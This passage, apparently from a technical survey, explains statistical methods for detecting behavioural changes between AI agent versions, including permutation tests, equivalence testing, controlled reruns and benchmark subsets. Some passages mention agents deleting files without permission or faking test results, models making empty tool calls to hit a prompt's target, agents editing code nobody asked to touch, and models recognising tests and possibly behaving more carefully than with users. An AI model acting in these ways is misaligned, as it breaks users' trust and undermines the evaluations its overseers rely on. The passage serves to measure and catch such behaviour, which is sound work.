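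The same formula works for single actions. For the profiles in the table, we can use a kernel that equals 1 when two actions are of the same type and 0 otherwise. Two random actions match 34% of the time if both come from the old version, 29.5% if both come from the new one, and 29.5% if one comes from each. The squared MMD is therefore 0.34 + 0.295 − 2 × 0.295 = 0.045.

For runs represented by coordinates, such as text embeddings, a common choice is the Gaussian kernel $\exp(-\lVert x-y\rVert^2/2\sigma^2)$, where $\sigma$ sets how close two runs must be to count as similar. Some kernels, including the Gaussian, give an MMD of zero only when the two distributions are identical (Liu and Gandy, 2026, *Kernel Tests of Equivalence*). A linear kernel lacks this property because it compares only averages. Suppose the old version takes 20 steps in every run, while the new one takes 10 steps in half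 its runs and 30 in the other half. Both average 20 steps, so the MMD is zero with a linear kernel but positive with a Gaussian kernel.

An MMD value is hard to interpret without knowing the kernel. *Bellman Contraction under MMD* (2026) notes that squared MMD values from different kernels are not comparable, so it compares kernels by how often a test based on each one detects a real difference.

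With recorded runs, the analyst replaces each expectation in the formula with an average over pairs of runs. The estimator in *Regularized f-Divergence Kernel Tests* (2026) leaves out the comparison of each run with itself:

$$\widehat{\mathrm{MMD}}^2=\frac{1}{n(n-1)}\sum_{i\neq i'}k(X_i,X_{i'})+\frac{1}{m(m-1)}\sum_{j\neq j'}k(Y_j,Y_{j'})-\frac{2}{nm}\sum_{i,j}k(X_i,Y_j)$$

where $n$ and $m$ are the numbers of old and new runs. A simpler estimator includes the self-comparisons, which make it positive on average even when nothing has changed. It is easy to confuse the two. *Modelling phylogeny in 16S rRNA gene sequencing datasets using string-based kernels* (2022), for example, prints the simpler formula but calls it unbiased. The confusion does little harm if the analyst uses a permutation test, described below, because the same bias then affects both sides of the comparison.

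Another approach uses only each run's nearest neighbour. *ASK-NN* (Zakharov, Oblovatny and Zaytsev, 2026) pools two samples and counts how many points from the reference sample have another reference point as their nearest neighbour. With 100 runs from each version, the old version as the reference, and no difference between them, the expected count is 100 × 99/199, or about 50. A count of 80 would show that the old version's runs lie close together and apart from the new version's. The method was designed to compare a prompt with a model's response. It could handle larger samples than MMD before running out of memory.

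### The permutation test

If replacing the old version made no difference to behaviour, the labels "old" and "new" are arbitrary, and shuffling them should produce gaps as large as the real one fairly often. A permutation test checks this directly:

1. Compute the gap between the old and new runs, using any measure.
2. Pool the runs and shuffle the version labels, keeping the number of runs with each label the same.
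3. Compute the gap again with the shuffled labels.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 many times, for example 2,000.
5. Count how many of the shuffled gaps are at least as large as the real one.

If that count is $c$ out of $B$ shuffles, the p-value is

$$p=\frac{c+1}{B+1}$$

The added 1 counts the real arrangement and prevents a p-value of zero. If 19 of 2,000 shuffles match or exceed the real gap, then $p$ = 20/2,001, or about 0.01. Analysts usually call a result significant when $p$ is below 0.05, which means accepting a false alarm in about 5% of comparisons where nothing has changed.

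The permutation test keeps false alarms to that rate with any number of runs. *A Kernel Two-Sample Test Invariant under Group Action* (2026) explains that when the two distributions are the same, the pooled observations are exchangeable, meaning that reordering them leaves their joint distribution unchanged. The real gap is then one draw from the same distribution as the shuffled gaps.

Very small samples can still make a significant result impossible. Suppose three old runs take 12, 14 and 15 steps, and three new runs take 18, 20 and 23. Every new run is longer than every old one, which is the clearest separation possible. But there are only 20 ways to divide six runs into two sets of three, and two of them give a gap this large, the actual division and the same division with the old and new labels swapped. The p-value therefore can't be lower than 2/20, or 0.10.

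### Shuffling runs and tasks, never steps

The test is valid only if the shuffled units are exchangeable. Suppose one of the new version's runs got stuck and repeated the same failing search 200 times. If the analyst shuffles single steps, every shuffle spreads those searches about evenly between the two versions. The shuffled gaps are then tiny, and the real gap looks very large by comparison even though it comes from one run. If the analyst shuffles whole runs, all 200 searches land on one side or the other in every shuffle, and the real gap no longer looks unusual.

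Zakharov and colleagues note a similar problem with tokens. Nearby tokens in a text depend strongly on one another, so they violate the standard tests' assumption that observations are independent.

Runs of the same task are also related, because some tasks are hard and some require a lot of reading. *Nonparametric Analysis of Clustered Multivariate Data* (2018) explains that the right way to shuffle clustered data depends on the design of the comparison. For agents, the clusters are tasks:

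| Design of the comparison | What to shuffle |
|---|---|
| different tasks for each version, one run per task | runs |
| different tasks for each version, several runs per task | whole tasks, each with all its runs |
| the same tasks for both versions | version labels within each task |

Shuffling whole tasks works only between tasks with the same number of runs, and it may leave few possible arrangements. It also can't correct for giving one version harder tasks than the other. Giving both versions the same tasks avoids these problems, and some statistical tests are designed for the paired passes and failures that result.

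Tests that ignore clusters can give too many false alarms. In simulations in *Permutation tests under a rotating sampling plan with clustered data* (2020), standard tests that ignored the clusters had false alarm rates of up to 14.2%, when the rate should have been 5%. A permutation procedure that accounted for the clusters brought the rate much closer to 5%.

### Effective sample size

Repeated runs of one task add less information than runs of new tasks. The within-task correlation $\rho$ measures how much less. It is 0 when runs of the same task are no more alike than runs of different tasks, and 1 when all runs of a task come out the same. If an analyst has $n$ runs in total, with $m$ runs of each task, the number of independent runs that would carry the same information about a version's average is

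$$n_{\text{eff}}=\frac{n}{1+(m-1)\rho}$$

Suppose an agent attempts 50 tasks four times each, and $\rho$ is 0.5. The 200 runs carry as much information as 200/(1 + 3 × 0.5) = 80 independent runs. Ten attempts per task would raise this only to about 91, and no number of attempts could raise it beyond 100. Attempting 200 different tasks once each would be equivalent to 200 independent runs.

Repeats are still needed to measure variation within a version. The loss is also smaller when both versions attempt the same 50 tasks, because comparing them task by task cancels out much of the variation between tasks.

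### When agents interact within a run

Some systems have several agents that exchange messages while they work. Zheng, Luo and Luu (2026) argue in *Social Interaction Breaks Replicate Independence in Controlled-Clone LLM Agents* that a run of such a system is one observation, even if it produces data from eight agents.

One study tested groups of eight copies of one model, Qwen3-122B, on dividing up a budget. Half of each group received a brief that emphasised some priorities, and the other half a brief that emphasised others. The agents in eight groups then held 30 rounds of conversations, while those in another five groups received the same briefs but never spoke. Every agent filled in a ten-item personality questionnaire, unrelated to the budget, before and after the experiment.

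The agents that had talked changed their answers more. Their scores moved by an average of 1.68 points in total across five traits, compared with 0.76 for the silent agents. In a second scenario with a different budget, the figures were 1.63 and 0.71.

The choice of unit had a large effect on the p-values. In the first scenario, the p-value was below one in ten million when the researchers treated every agent as independent, and 0.0008 when they treated each group as one observation. In the second scenario, they also compared groups that had briefs and conversations with groups that had neither. The p-value was 0.002 when they counted agents and 0.0545 when they counted groups, so the result was significant at the usual 0.05 level only when they counted agents. Only three groups had neither briefs nor conversations, which is very few for a group-level test.

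The evidence that conversation itself makes agents dependent is weaker than the paper's title suggests. The highest correlation between agents in the same group, 0.129, was among agents that never spoke. At that correlation, 40 agents are equivalent to 21 independent ones. Among agents that had talked, the correlations were −0.079 and 0.034. All these estimates are imprecise because each comes from only five or eight groups.

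The researchers also had some agents write privately for as long as the others had talked. Private writing produced about three-quarters of the extra shift in questionnaire answers, and the remaining difference between it and conversation wasn't significant in either scenario. Much of the shift may therefore come from having a long history of generated text, whether or not other agents contributed to it.

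Counting each group as one observation is still the right choice. Agents that read one another's messages can pass on the same mistake, and the analyst can't know beforehand how often they will. If the agents are nearly independent, each group's average will be more precise.

### Testing for perspective shifts across many agents

An organisation may want to know which of many agents have changed, or whether a whole group has. *Detecting Perspective Shifts in Multi-Agent Systems* (Bridgeford and Helm, 2026) presents tests for both that need only the agents' inputs and outputs. Every agent answers the same set of questions on two dates, several times per question on each date. The method converts the answers into embeddings and averages the embeddings for each question. It then places every agent on a low-dimensional map, once for each date, so that agents with similar answers lie near each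 other.

The test for a single agent measures how far the agent moved on the map between two dates. It then pools the agent's answers from both dates, randomly reassigns them to the two dates, and measures the distance again. Repeating this shows what distances to expect if the date made no difference. In simulations where nothing had changed, the test gave false alarms 5% to 10% of the time instead of the intended 5%, because shuffling one agent's answers also disturbs the map it shares with the others. A variant that uses separate answers to build the map and to test for movement had a false alarm rate close to 5%, but was slightly less likely to detect real changes.

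The group test shuffles whole agents by swapping each agent's two dates with probability one half. After each round of swaps, it measures the gap between the group's positions on the two dates. This is much faster, and its false alarm rate stayed near 5% in the simulations. But it treats the agents as independent, which would be hard to defend if they had been talking to each other.

Bridgeford and Helm applied the tests to 99 simulated members of the US Congress. All used the same small language model, Ministral 8B, and each had access to one politician's Twitter posts up to a given date. They chose 14 dates between 2018 and 2024 and asked 100 questions on each of three topics, 25 times per question. Public health was the topic of interest, because the Covid-19 pandemic should have affected it. General politics and confectionery were the controls.

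The agents changed on all three topics, even confectionery, so a significant change on public health would have been weak evidence of a pandemic effect. The timing of the changes was more informative. For public health, the largest shifts clustered around the first two years of the pandemic, with a rank correlation of 0.51 between the size of a shift and its closeness to the middle of that period ($p$ = 0.014). The correlation was 0.34 for general politics ($p$ = 0.11) and 0.01 for confectionery.

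These correlations come from only 13 intervals between dates, so the difference between 0.51 and 0.34 could easily be due to chance. The contrast with confectionery is clearer, and it supports using control questions or control tasks that a suspected cause should not affect.

Because the model stayed the same, the shifts must have come mainly from the posts it could retrieve. If the model and the tools had changed as well, the test could not have separated their effects. The test also treats each answer as independent of earlier ones, which suits separate questions but not agents that carry memory from one task to the next.

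### Rare behaviour

The behaviours that matter most are often rare, such as deleting a user's files or faking a test result, so a sample of runs may contain none even if the agent sometimes does them. If the true rate is $p$, the probability of no occurrences in 300 independent runs is $(1-p)^{300}$. This is about 5% when $p$ is 1%, so a rate of about 1% is still plausible after 300 runs with no occurrences. As a rule of thumb, the 95% upper confidence bound on the rate after $n$ runs with no occurrences is about $3/n$.

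Detecting an increase takes even more runs. A test's power is its probability of detecting a real change of a given size. For a change in a rate from $p_1$ to $p_2$, with a significance level of 5% and a power of 80%, each version needs about

$$n\approx\frac{(1.96+0.84)^2\,\left[p_1(1-p_1)+p_2(1-p_2)\right]}{(p_2-p_1)^2}$$

independent runs. Here 1.96 comes from the significance level and 0.84 from the power.

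| Old rate | New rate | Runs needed per version |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.2% | about 23,500 |
| 1% | 2% | about 2,300 |
| 1% | 5% | about 280 |
| 10% | 20% | about 200 |

If each task has four runs and $\rho$ is 0.5, the number of runs needed rises from 2,300 to about 5,800. Comparing the versions on the same tasks may reduce that number.

Suppose a behaviour never occurs in 300 runs of the old version and occurs in five of 300 runs of the new one. If the version made no difference, each of the five occurrences would be about equally likely to come from either version. The probability that all five come from the same version is about 2 × (1/2)⁵, or 6%, just above the usual 5% threshold for significance. A sixth occurrence in the new version would lower it to 3%. But if the behaviour were destructive, five cases would be a good reason to delay a release whatever the p-value, because reading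 those runs could show what went wrong.

Testers can reduce the number of runs they need by choosing tasks that tend to provoke the behaviour. If the behaviour's rate on those tasks doubles from 10% to 20%, about 200 runs per version are enough to detect the change. The result applies to the chosen tasks and does not give the rate in ordinary use.

### Testing many features at once

Analysts usually compare two versions on more than one measure. If an analyst tests all 120 of the most specific categories in Act-ONOMY, the classification scheme described earlier, about six will show a significant difference at the 5% level even if nothing has changed, and reporting only those six would wrongly suggest that the versions differ.

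The Bonferroni correction divides the significance level by the number of tests. Holm's method applies a less strict threshold to each successive p-value, starting from the smallest, and stops at the first one that fails. Both limit the probability of even one false alarm among all the tests to 5%. The Benjamini-Hochberg procedure limits the false discovery rate, which is the expected share of false alarms among the results it counts as significant. It finds the largest p-value that is below its own threshold, and counts that result and every result with a smaller p-value as significant.

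The table applies all three correction methods to five invented results. Each method's column shows the threshold for each p-value and whether the method accepts the result.

| Feature | p-value | Bonferroni | Holm | Benjamini-Hochberg |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| reads before first edit | 0.001 | 0.010, yes | 0.010, yes | 0.010, yes |
| share of test actions | 0.012 | 0.010, no | 0.0125, yes | 0.020, yes |
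| run length | 0.014 | 0.010, no | 0.0167, yes | 0.030, yes |
| failed commands | 0.030 | 0.010, no | 0.025, no | 0.040, yes |
| web searches | 0.200 | 0.010, no | no (stopped) | 0.050, no |

Controlling the false discovery rate makes sense when the results are leads for someone to check in the logs, since a few false leads take little time to rule out. A stricter correction is better when a single result would block a release or support an accusation.

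The Benjamini-Hochberg guarantee holds for independent tests and for some kinds of dependence, but it may not cover action shares, because a rise in one forces others down. A permutation test can account for this dependence. In each shuffle of the runs between the two sets, the analyst puts the features on a common scale, computes the gap for each one, and keeps only the largest. An observed gap is significant if it exceeds 95% of these largest gaps. All the features go through the same shuffles, so the threshold reflects how they move together.

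The number of shuffles also has to be large enough for p-values to fall below the corrected threshold. With 2,000 shuffles, the smallest possible p-value is 1/2,001, or about 0.0005. The Bonferroni threshold for 120 categories is 0.0004, so no category could pass, however much it had changed.

Testing the same feature every week creates the same problem, and continuously monitoring a deployed agent or hosted model requires methods that account for repeated testing.

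### Showing that nothing important changed

Developers often want to show that an update didn't change behaviour, but an ordinary significance test can't show this at any sample size. A non-significant result may only mean there were too few runs. Liu and Gandy add that, in practice, a test with a large enough sample will reject the claim that two distributions are identical, since real distributions almost never match exactly.

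Equivalence testing reverses the burden of proof. It starts by assuming that the versions differ by at least a margin $\theta$, which the analyst fixes in advance:

$$H_0: D(P,Q)\ge\theta \qquad\text{against}\qquad H_1: D(P,Q)<\theta$$

Here $D$ is the chosen measure of difference. Rejecting $H_0$ is evidence that any difference is smaller than the margin. With too few runs, the test fails to reject $H_0$, so researchers can't establish equivalence just by using a small sample.

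For a difference in rates, the usual method is a pair of one-sided tests. One checks that the new rate isn't more than the margin below the old one, and the other checks that it isn't more than the margin above. Both tests pass at the 5% level when the whole 90% confidence interval for the difference lies inside the margin.

Suppose two versions each attempt a separate set of 500 tasks and both solve exactly 60%. The 90% interval for the difference runs from −5.1 to +5.1 percentage points. Because the interval extends beyond 5 points in either direction, this comparison can't establish equivalence within 5 points, even though the scores are identical. An 80% chance of establishing it would require about 1,600 independent runs per version, or fewer if both versions attempted the same tasks.

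Elcock, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *How LLM Task-Adaptation Reshapes Alignment*, used a margin of 5 percentage points to study how further training on a task affects a model's other behaviour. They trained four small models on mathematics or programming, once with supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model to imitate example solutions, and once with reinforcement learning, which rewards solutions that pass an automatic check. They compared each trained model with its original on 15 aspects of behaviour, such as refusing harmful requests and avoiding false claims, and applied Holm's correction across the measures.

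| Training method | Shifted | Equivalent | Indeterminate |
|---|---|---|---|
| supervised fine-tuning | 18 of 60 | 32 of 60 | 10 of 60 |
| reinforcement learning | 3 of 60 | 47 of 60 | 10 of 60 |

An ordinary significance test would have merged the last two columns into "no significant difference". Separating them shows that reinforcement learning left most behaviour nearly unchanged and that ten comparisons for each method are unresolved.

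The distinction mattered more when the researchers looked at 112 narrower measures for two of the models. They penalized departures from the original model during supervised fine-tuning. At the strongest penalty, the number of shifted measures fell from 32 to 13, while the number of equivalent measures rose from 33 to 46. The indeterminate group grew from 47 to 53, so the drop in detected shifts was only partly matched by a rise in measures shown to be equivalent.

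These were small models answering questions, and the researchers trained each combination of model, method and data only once. The results may differ for agents in long runs, or even for a second training run with the same data.

A single margin also can't suit every behaviour. Five points is a reasonable tolerance for a success rate of 60%. But if an agent's rate of deleting files without permission rose from 0.5% to 5%, a 4.5-point increase, the two versions would still pass the equivalence test given enough runs. Rare and harmful behaviours need much smaller margins, or margins that limit the ratio between the two rates.

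Liu and Gandy extend equivalence testing to whole distributions, using MMD to measure the difference. Their version based on a normal approximation can give too many false claims of equivalence when the margin is small. A bootstrap version, which resamples the recorded data, controls this error better but has less power.

Choosing a margin is hard here because it is unclear what an MMD of 0.1 means for someone who uses the agent, and a margin chosen for one kernel doesn't carry over to another. Liu and Gandy suggest deriving the margin from the smallest difference the test could detect with a given power. This is practical, but the margin then depends on the amount of data, and a difference too small to detect in a small study could still be important.

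### Detectable differences and important ones

With enough runs, almost any change becomes detectable. If each version has 100,000 independent runs and the share that read a file before editing rises from 40.0% to 40.6%, the p-value is about 0.006. The change is probably real, but hardly anyone would notice it. In the earlier example, five destructive runs out of 300 mattered a lot but were not statistically significant. A p-value measures how surprising the data would be if nothing had changed, so it depends on both the number of runs and the size of the change.

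Reporting the size of a change with a confidence interval avoids part of this problem. "Reading before editing rose by 0.6 points, with a 95% interval of 0.2 to 1.0" lets a reader see that the change is both real and small. An interval is not enough for an overall measure such as a divergence. The 0.025 bits in the first example came from an agent that read less and edited more. A new version that spent 5% of its actions deleting files, which the old version never did, would also score about 0.025 bits if its other actions kept their relative proportions. The two changes could also have the same p-value, so a reader needs to know which actions changed to judge how important each change is.

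## Rerunning the same tasks on two versions

A statistical test can show that two sets of runs differ, but if the two versions worked on different tasks, the tasks may explain the difference. Giving both versions the same tasks under the same conditions rules that out.

### Keeping everything else the same

In a controlled rerun, the two versions differ in only one component, such as the model or the system prompt. Both start from the same files and have the same tools, network access, computing resources and limits on time and steps. Each version attempts each task several times, and the same tests grade both. Runs of the two versions should alternate, so that a busy hour on the servers affects both about equally.

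In *Dissecting Model Behavior Through Agent Trajectories*, Gupta, Chaturvedi and colleagues (2026) found, as Anthropic's engineers did, that looser limits help agents succeed more often on Terminal-Bench 2.0. Removing the memory and time limits raised success rates by roughly 5% to 10%. They also counted every crashed run as a failure, even when the test machinery caused the crash, because leaving such runs out can inflate a score.

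Comparing two models on the same scaffold can still be unfair, because the scaffold may suit one of them better. Gupta and colleagues found that Claude models worked better when the prompt gave them a target such as 50 or more tool calls. With the same prompt, Gemini and Grok models often made empty tool calls until they reached the target. If a team replaced Claude with Gemini and kept this prompt, the change in behaviour would be real, but it would come from the combination of model and prompt. To separate their effects, the team would need to run experiments that vary both.

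### Why pairing by task helps

Suppose the old version solves 60 of 100 tasks and the new one solves 62, with one run per task.

| | New version solves it | New version fails |
|---|---|---|
| Old version solves it | 50 | 10 |
| Old version fails | 12 | 28 |

Only the 22 tasks that one version solved and the other failed are evidence of which version is better. The 50 that both solved and the 28 that neither solved reflect the difficulty of the tasks.

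If the versions had attempted separate sets of 100 tasks, one might have received more hard tasks by chance. The standard error of the two-point difference would then be 6.9 points. With the same tasks, it is 4.7 points. Separate sets would need about 217 tasks per version to match that precision.

With $n$ tasks and $m$ runs of each task per version, the variance of the measured difference is

$$\frac{1}{n}\left(\sigma_\Delta^2+\frac{\overline{p(1-p)}+\overline{q(1-q)}}{m}\right)$$

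where $p$ and $q$ are a task's probabilities of success with the old and new versions, the bars denote averages over tasks, and $\sigma_\Delta^2$ measures how much the true change $q-p$ varies between tasks. Variation in difficulty that affects both versions equally doesn't appear in the formula. More runs per task shrink only the second term, so beyond some point adding tasks helps more than adding runs.

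McNemar's test uses only the tasks on which the versions disagree. If the versions are equally good, each disagreement is as likely to favour one as the other, like a coin toss. The exact p-value is the probability of a split at least as uneven as 10 to 12 in 22 tosses:

$$p=2\sum_{k=0}^{10}\binom{22}{k}\left(\frac12\right)^{22}\approx 0.83$$

This is far from significant. With 22 disagreements, the split would have to be at least 17 to 5 for the p-value to fall below 0.05.

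### When a lost task is a regression

A p-value of 0.83 does not rule out real regressions in the ten tasks that worked before and have now failed, which matters to anyone who relies on one of them. McNemar's test compares the number of gains with the number of losses, so a new version could permanently break ten tasks, fix twelve others and still get this result.

But the ten failures may also be due to chance. A single version might always solve 39 of the tasks, never solve 17, and solve each of the remaining 44 half the time. It would average 61 solved tasks, and two passes over the set would disagree on an average of 22 tasks, 11 in each direction. The table could therefore have come from running one unchanged version twice.

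Changes of this kind are common in real data. In *Trajectory-Aware Benchmark Subset Selection for Cost-Efficient Software Engineering Agent Regression Testing*, Ayyad, Wang and colleagues (2026) compared six runs of SWE-bench Verified by OpenHands, an open-source scaffold, with different models and settings. On average, 21% of the tasks had different outcomes between two runs. In most of these cases, a newer model solved a task that an older one had failed, so the models account for much of the difference. However, each model attempted each task only once, so we can't tell which individual changes were lasting.

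The remedy is to rerun the ten lost tasks with both versions and compare only the new results. The analyst chose these tasks because the old version passed them and the new one failed, which favours tasks on which the old version was lucky or the new one unlucky. The gap will therefore usually shrink in the fresh runs.

Suppose each version makes ten new attempts at one of these tasks. If the old version succeeds nine times and the new one once, Fisher's exact test, which compares two success rates from small samples, gives a p-value of about 0.001. Eight successes against two gives 0.02. Testing ten tasks requires a stricter threshold, which is 0.005 under the Bonferroni correction. Only the first result meets it. With five attempts per version, no result could meet it, because even five successes against none gives 0.008.

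### AgentAssay and the cost of repeating runs

Running each of ten tasks ten times on two versions takes 200 runs, and repeating every task in a large benchmark takes thousands. *AgentAssay* (Bhardwaj, 2026) describes open-source software meant to make such testing cheaper.

For each task, the software runs the agent repeatedly and computes a confidence interval for its success rate. The verdict is "pass" if the whole interval is at or above a required rate, "fail" if the whole interval is below it, and "inconclusive" otherwise. If the required rate is 85%, an agent that succeeds in 45 of 50 runs gets an inconclusive verdict, because the interval runs from about 79% to 96%. With 180 successes in 200 runs, the interval starts just above 85% and the agent passes. When the software compares two versions, it gives a "fail" only if the difference is statistically significant and at least as large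 as a threshold chosen beforehand. If the result is inconclusive, a person makes the release decision.

Besides the four methods below, AgentAssay can reduce the cost of testing by running some of the trials on a cheaper model and by using results from earlier tests as a starting point.

The sequential probability ratio test, which Abraham Wald developed in the 1940s, can end testing early by updating a running total after each run. In a test to distinguish a success rate of 90% from one of 80%, each success adds $\ln(0.8/0.9)=-0.118$ to the total and each failure adds $\ln(0.2/0.1)=0.693$. With error rates of 5% and 10%, the agent passes when the total reaches −2.25 and fails when it reaches 2.89, so an agent that never fails a run passes after 20. Bhardwaj's formulas give an average of about 54 runs whether the true rate is 90% or 80%, although the paper's example gives 52 and 34. A test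 with a fixed number of runs would need about 100.

**Behavioural fingerprints.** The software summarises each run as 14 numbers, covering the tools used, the length of the run, the types of action, errors and recoveries, and cost. It compares the average fingerprints of the old and new versions, $\bar f_b$ and $\bar f_c$, with Hotelling's test, which extends the familiar t-test to several measurements at once:

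$$T^2=\frac{n_b n_c}{n_b+n_c}(\bar f_b-\bar f_c)^\top S^{-1}(\bar f_b-\bar f_c)$$

Here $n_b$ and $n_c$ are the numbers of runs, and $S$ records how the measurements vary and move together within a version. This test can detect that a version uses different tools even if it succeeds just as often.

**Adaptive numbers of trials.** About ten calibration runs measure how much the fingerprints vary, and agents that vary little get fewer runs. The formula for the number of runs looks unsafe. In Bhardwaj's example, it gives five runs to detect a shift of 0.5, which a safety margin raises to between 15 and 25, while the paper's general formula for the fingerprint test gives about 209 for the same shift. The adaptive formula appears to count low variation twice, because the shift is already measured relative to the agent's normal variation.

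**Reusing recorded runs.** Some checks, such as whether an agent ever broke a stated rule, can use existing recordings. Comparing the new version against recordings of the old one also halves the number of new runs, but conditions may have changed since the old runs.

### How Bhardwaj measured the savings

Bhardwaj claims cost reductions of 78% to 100%, based on four models working on shopping, customer support and programming tasks. Bhardwaj compared five procedures, repeating each one 25 times for each of ten combinations of model and task type.

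The baseline procedure used 100 runs, while early stopping used 22 in every repetition, a 78% saving. The agents never failed, so the running total always reached the limit at the same point. Early stopping would save fewer runs for an agent whose success rate was close to the required one.

The full procedure saved 100% because it made no new runs. But Bhardwaj also explains that testing a new version for regressions requires new runs of that version. The 100% figure therefore applies to checks on existing recordings, not to the comparison a developer needs before a release.

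Bhardwaj also reports that fingerprints detected behavioural changes 86% of the time, compared with 0% for success rates. However, Bhardwaj does not mention an altered version when describing the experiment, and tests with deliberately introduced regressions were still in preparation. If the agents had not changed, the 86% would be a false alarm rate.

The runs were also very short. In the paper's main set of 5,250 runs, they averaged between 106 and 561 tokens depending on the model, whereas the runs Gill and colleagues describe often exceed 100,000. Early stopping is a sound method with a long history, but these experiments don't show how much the whole system would save on real agents.

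### Running a tenth of the benchmark

Another way to save money is to run fewer tasks. A single pass over SWE-bench Verified used between 335 million and 945 million tokens in the six OpenHands runs that Ayyad and colleagues examined. They tried to choose a small subset of tasks whose success rate would match that of the full set. Their method works as follows:

1. Group the tasks by how many earlier runs solved them.
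2. Remove words such as "passed" from the recorded runs, along with names that identify the repository, so that the text describes what the agent did and not how the run ended.
3. Convert the steps of each run into text embeddings and combine them into one list of numbers.
4. From each group, choose the tasks whose runs lie closest to the group's average, in proportion to the group's size.

They tested this in three scenarios, always choosing tasks from earlier runs and checking the estimate on later ones. In the first, OpenHands repeated 3,188 tasks with the same model, for a total of 25,279 runs. In the second, OpenHands attempted SWE-bench Verified with six combinations of model and settings. The third used seven passes over the same benchmark by five scaffolds. The models also differed, so this scenario does not isolate the effect of the scaffold.

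The table shows the typical error, in percentage points, when estimating the full success rate from 10% of the tasks.

| What changed | Tasks chosen at random | Random choice within outcome groups | Most typical runs within outcome groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| nothing | 5.1 | 2.5 | no figure given |
| model or settings | 7.3 | 5.0 | 4.3 |
| scaffold | 7.2 | 4.2 | 4.0 |

Most of the improvement comes from grouping tasks by past outcomes, which needs no analysis of the runs. Choosing typical runs adds less, and when the scaffold changed, this added benefit disappeared for subsets of 20% or more. Choosing typical runs does protect somewhat against an unlucky random draw. When the model changed, the largest error with this method was 8.6 points, compared with 9.6 for an ordinary random draw within the groups and 15.9 for an unlucky one.

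For the model and scaffold scenarios, Ayyad and colleagues built 1,000 artificial benchmarks of 250 tasks each, so a 10% subset had only 25 tasks. With errors of four or five points, a subset that small could reveal a collapse but would easily miss a three-point drop. But they measured the error in each run's score, not in the difference between two versions' scores on the same subset. The error in the difference may be smaller, because an unusually easy or hard subset would tend to raise or lower both scores together.

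A subset is much worse at finding individual regressions. In the earlier example, a random tenth of the tasks would include only one of the ten lost tasks on average. Ayyad and colleagues acknowledge that choosing typical tasks may also leave out unusual failures. They suggest using the subset to check changes during the week and running the full benchmark before each weekly release. Their 10% subset used 10.48% of the tokens, so the saving is at least predictable.

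### Comparing how the agents worked

A controlled rerun also lets researchers compare how the agents worked, including on tasks that have no score. *Projecting the Emerging Mindset of SWE Agent* (Zhuo and Liu, 2026) uses 408 runs of an agent that can read and explain code but not edit it. Of these, 384 are single runs of each combination of four models, four kinds of task, six code repositories and four prompting conditions. In the other 24, an outside coach could give the agent hints or reject its conclusions.

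The prompting conditions work like versions that differ only in their instructions. The first prompt set no special limits. The second stated a 12-turn limit and included a reminder to finish. The third included instructions to rely on evidence in the code and treat prior knowledge of the project as a weak hint. The fourth combined the second and third.

Zhuo and Liu examined the runs in five ways: the amount of activity, the order of events over time, the transitions between actions, a language model's judgement of the conclusions, and the parts of the code that the agent visited. They did not score the runs as pass or fail.

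With the 12-turn budget, all four models took fewer turns, opened fewer files and read fewer lines, but most spent more time and wrote more reasoning per turn. GPT-4.1 went from about 5 seconds per turn to more than 15, while GPT-4o changed little. Total running time fell, so a comparison of totals would have missed the increase per turn. Zhuo and Liu could not tell how much of the extra time came from the model and how much from slow servers, although slow servers wouldn't explain the longer reasoning.

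The instruction to rely on evidence barely changed how much the agent did. It may still have changed what the agent based its conclusions on, but counts of turns and files don't measure that. Each combination had only one run, so only the averages are informative.

### Tracking progress towards a known repair

For tasks with a known solution, it is possible to measure how close the agent is at each step. Gupta and colleagues do this by comparing the agent's edits with repairs that have passed all the tests. If $\phi(x_t)$ is the set of changes the agent has made by time $t$, and $\phi(x^*)$ is the set of changes in a known repair, the distance is

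$$D(t)=\min_{x^*}\left(1-\frac{|\phi(x_t)\cap\phi(x^*)|}{|\phi(x^*)|}\right)$$

This is the share of the nearest known repair that is still missing. It starts at 1 and reaches 0 when the agent's edits include a complete repair.

Suppose the only known repair changes ten lines. The agent gets seven of them right, undoes three of those, and later completes all ten. Its distance from the repair goes from 1 to 0.3, back up to 0.6, and then to 0. Backtracking is the gap between the current distance and the best one so far, so it is 0.3 after the agent undoes the three lines. Another run might reach the same repair without backtracking, and each would count as one success.

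Gupta and colleagues applied this and other measures to about 154,000 runs by 38 models, with five runs of each benchmark per model. They report that model families differed in how much they backtracked, how they balanced editing and testing, and when they moved from exploring to editing. These differences held across benchmarks and appeared even between families with nearly the same success rates.

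Average progress curves are easy to misread. If every run completes the repair in a single edit, half of them early and half near the end, the average distance between those times is 0.5, although no run was half finished. Gupta and colleagues therefore also compute the share of runs that have not yet reached each distance. They measure time as a fraction of the run, so a new version that takes twice as many steps can produce the same curve as the old one.

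The distance also doesn't count unnecessary edits, so an agent that reproduces the whole repair but breaks something else can appear to have solved the task even though it fails the tests. An agent that finds a correct repair unlike any known one can appear far from a solution. The measure is therefore most useful alongside the test results. For the ten lost tasks in the earlier example, it could show whether the new version never came near the repair or found it and then undid it.

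### Test runs and deployed runs

A controlled rerun shows how two versions differ on the chosen tasks, but those tasks may not resemble users' actual work. Suppose a new version gains 5 points on bug repairs and loses 10 on database changes. If the test set is 80% bug repairs and 20% database changes, the new version scores 2 points higher overall. If users ask for equal amounts of each, its success rate in use is 2.5 points lower. Reweighting the results to match the real task mix corrects this, but only for kinds of work that the test set includes.

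The mismatch tends to grow as users find new uses for an agent while the test tasks stay the same. Tasks that every version solves also stop showing improvements. Gupta and colleagues found that the public test environments for SWE-Bench Pro, a harder set of repair tasks, contained repository history from after each task's starting point, which raised success rates by up to 6.9% for the affected models. A version that searched this history more often would seem to have improved at repairing code, but an agent in normal use can't look up a repair that nobody has written yet.

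Models may also recognise that they are being tested. In *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated*, Needham, Edkins and colleagues (2025) gave models 1,000 prompts and transcripts, some from tests and some from real use. Gemini 2.5 Pro told them apart with an AUROC of 0.83, where 0.5 is guessing, and models did better on agent runs than on chats. The study did not measure whether models act differently when they recognise a test. If they do, pairing runs by task does not remove the effect. A new version that recognises tests more often than the old one could behave more carefully in every rerun without being any more careful with users.

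## Searching for differences nobody specified in advance

A metric detects only the kind of change it was designed to measure. Suppose a new version of a coding agent fixes bugs as often as the old one, with as many steps and the same mix of actions, but has started rewriting nearby code that nobody asked it to touch. Counting steps, tests or solved tasks would not reveal this. A general test such as MMD might show that the runs differ, but it would not show how they differ.

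Some researchers therefore have a language model read the outputs of two models and propose differences in plain words, such as "the new model gives shorter answers". They call this model diffing, after the programs that list the changed lines between two copies of a file. Most of the results below concern single replies to one prompt, and those from whole agent runs come at the end of the section.

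### From paired replies to hypotheses

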